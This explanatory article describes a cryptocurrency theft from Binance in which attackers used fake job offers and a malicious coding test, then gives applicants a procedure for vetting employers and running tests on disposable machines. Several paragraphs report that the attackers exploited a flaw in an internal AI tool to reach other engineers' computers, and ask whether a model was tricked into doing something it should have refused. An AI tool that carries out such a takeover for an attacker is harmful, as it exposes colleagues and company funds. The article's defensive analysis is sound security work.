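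On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over A's and C's computers. A's computer held a token, a stored credential for starting new programs on the wallet servers. Nine days later, the attackers logged in to C's computer, used A's token and ran a script that sent them money from Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet. Five wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. The last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56.

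The attackers didn't need the wallets' secret keys, and Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence of a leak. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that Binance's own systems signed every transaction.

The table lists checks that might have broken the chain. It has the benefit of hindsight.

| Step | Check | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered download, June | Getting the tool from its own site, not an advertisement | Engineer A |
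| Fictitious company, September | Looking for its customers or former staff | Engineer B |
| Test on a work computer, September | Using a disposable machine, or blocking unapproved code | Engineer B, or the IT department |
| Malware on B's computer, until 20 October | Reporting the test, or noticing unusual activity | Engineer B if he suspected anything, or the security team |
| Internal AI tool, 20 October | Stopping one person's login from reaching other people's computers | The team that ran the tool |
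| Stored token, 29 October | Having a second person approve new programs on the wallet servers | The wallet team |
| Payments, 29 October | Holding unusually large transfers until a person approves them | The wallet team |

Engineer B could have made three of these checks and Binance five, so it would be unfair to blame only him. The June infection also gave Binance a reason to warn A's colleagues about strangers offering jobs. Candid.Technology, citing an FBI notice, reports that TraderTraitor often targets several employees of the same company at once.

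In September 2024, the FBI advised companies with access to large amounts of cryptocurrency to block work devices from downloading or running anything except approved programs. This is hard to apply to developers, who run new code all day. It also may not stop a malicious coding test, which may need only a program the company has already approved, such as the one that runs JavaScript. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of the developers' work.

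A person can't approve every payment from a hot wallet either. One of the wallets in the theft has processed more than 31 million transactions, according to Donnelly. Binance could hold just the largest transfers, but that would make some honest customers wait. An alert warned staff about large transfers during the theft, but AsiaOne reports that suspending withdrawals didn't stop them all. While the money was leaving, staff had to work out new procedures for cancelling the attackers' permissions. Binance and others froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

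### How much AI mattered

Segal argues that the attackers' use of the victim's AI was the only new part of the theft. They could have carried out every other step, from the tampered download to the misuse of A's token, without AI. His company sells software that detects suspicious activity in Zoom calls, which might give him a reason to emphasise AI-generated interviewers, but he says that anyone who offers a reliable way to recognise a fake employer is guessing.

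Earlier cases support him. The Record describes a 2023 warning from GitHub that the same group was posing as recruiters and developers. In March 2024, one of its members posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and gave a malicious job test to an employee of Ginco, a Japanese wallet software company. According to Particle News, the attackers used the employee's credentials to get into Ginco's systems and later stole $308 million from the exchange DMM Bitcoin.

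It is less clear how much the AI tool itself contributed. *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited a flaw in it, but press accounts don't explain what the tool could do or what the flaw was. AI mattered more if the attackers tricked a model into doing something it should have refused. If the tool could simply run commands on other engineers' computers, an ordinary remote-management program with the same access would have been just as useful to them.

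Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, gives AI a larger role, saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). He also told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day (Ingham, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, 2026). Neither remark is evidence that these thieves used AI, and a count of hacks doesn't show how many involved it. Zhao also has a reason to prefer an explanation that draws attention away from Binance's controls.

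Fake employers can use the same AI tools as fake applicants, and can also have a model write a company's website and staff biographies. In Binance's *Scammers Created an AI Hologram of Me to Scam Unsuspecting Projects*, an executive says fraudsters used a deepfake of him to meet people who wanted their cryptocurrencies listed on the exchange. He found out when some of them thanked him for meetings he never attended.

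There is less evidence that fake employers depend on such tools. Maxwell needed only a forum post, some private messages and an infected project, all of which a person could produce without AI. The security company Sophos found an attackers' web page with a misspelled word and odd phrasing, which a language model would probably have corrected.

AI probably does more to increase the number of attempted frauds than to make any one of them possible. A fraudster who has to write every message and invent every colleague by hand can approach only a few people a week. Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 by early November. Without comparable figures for earlier years, this doesn't show that AI caused an increase. As with résumés, careful writing doesn't show that an employer is genuine.

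### The applicant's procedure

The first two steps are worth taking before an interview and also protect people who aren't developers. The fourth step matters most because it works even if the applicant hasn't noticed anything wrong.

1. **Find the company in records it doesn't control.** Its website, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its social media accounts are all content cues. A company register is better, but registration proves only that someone filed the forms. Hassan, in *CZ Warns of Advanced North Korean Hackers Posing as Job Candidates*, names two front companies, Blocknovas LLC and Softglide LLC, that North Korean operatives had legally registered in the US under false identities. A customer or former employee whom the applicant finds independently is stronger evidence. The job site may be fake as well: Validin's *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025)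 describes one aimed at American AI specialists. Genuine startups may have few records, so an applicant who finds little should ask for a customer or investor to contact, and look up that person's details separately.
2. **Contact the company by a route the recruiter didn't supply.** If the recruiter claims to work for a known company, the applicant can call its main number and ask whether the recruiter works there and the job is open. An outside recruitment agency may be genuine even if the receptionist has never heard of it, so the applicant should ask for the hiring department. This step exposes someone who borrows a real company's name. It is little use against an invented company, where an accomplice may answer the phone.
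3. **Don't treat a video call as proof.** Engineer B met the supposed chief executive on video. Even if the face was real, the call couldn't show that the company existed.
4. **Run the test only on a disposable machine.** This can be a virtual machine on the applicant's own computer, a cheap rented server or an old laptop that the applicant wipes afterwards. It should have no shared folders, saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets or access to an employer's systems. The applicant shouldn't log in to their usual accounts on it, and should delete it after the test. An online coding workspace will also do, unless it is linked to an account that holds the applicant's other projects.
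5. **Ask for another format if the test seems risky.** The applicant could work in the interviewer's own online editor while sharing a screen, or explain in writing how they would solve the problem. A refusal is only weak evidence of fraud, since many large employers give everyone the same test. A request to use a work computer is much more suspicious, because a genuine employer has no reason to want its test on another company's machine.

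Opening a link in a browser does not reliably show whether it is safe. In one case Sophos describes, the supposed employer sent a command to start an assessment. The command fetched malware, but anyone who opened the same site in a browser saw an ordinary error page and might have assumed the link was broken. Sophos also found an attackers' web address that was registered and used in a campaign on the same day. An applicant can look up an address's registration date in a public directory, though honest new companies also have recently registered addresses.

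Reading the code before running it isn't enough either, because the harmful part may be in one of the many packages the project installs. Those need the same checks as any other unfamiliar package. Some code editors can also run parts of a project as soon as the user opens the folder and marks it as trusted, so the applicant should open the project for the first time on the disposable machine.

Segal says that a disposable virtual machine costs nothing and "removes the entire attack". That is roughly true of the coding test if nothing valuable ever enters the machine, but it wouldn't have protected engineer A from the tampered download in June. A virtual machine on a work laptop may still be able to reach the current employer's network, so the applicant should use their own equipment.

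No reliable figure exists for how many coding tests are malicious. If one in 500 is, and cleaning up an infection takes the applicant 100 hours, the average loss is 12 minutes per test. Setting up a virtual machine may take longer than that the first time, but restoring a clean copy for the next test takes a minute or two. This estimate excludes losses to an employer whose credentials were on the computer.

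Honest employers can make these checks easier by listing open jobs and a contact number on their own site, providing a browser-based test that works with screen readers, and telling applicants never to use a work computer. That way, applicants aren't at a disadvantage if they can't afford a second computer or don't know how to set up a virtual machine.

### If the test has already run

The FBI advises people who suspect an infection to disconnect the computer from the internet immediately but leave it switched on, because turning it off can destroy traces that investigators need. They should also save screenshots of the messages, change their passwords from a different device, and report the case, in the US to the Internet Crime Complaint Center. If the computer held an employer's credentials, the employer needs to know the same day so it can cancel them.

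That call is hard to make, since the employee has to admit to looking for another job, possibly on a company laptop. Segal doesn't know whether this reluctance played any part at Binance, but B ran the test in September, at least 20 days before the attackers took over his colleagues' computers. An early report could have stopped them. Segal recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports running something harmful while job hunting. Without such a promise, he expects late and incomplete reports.
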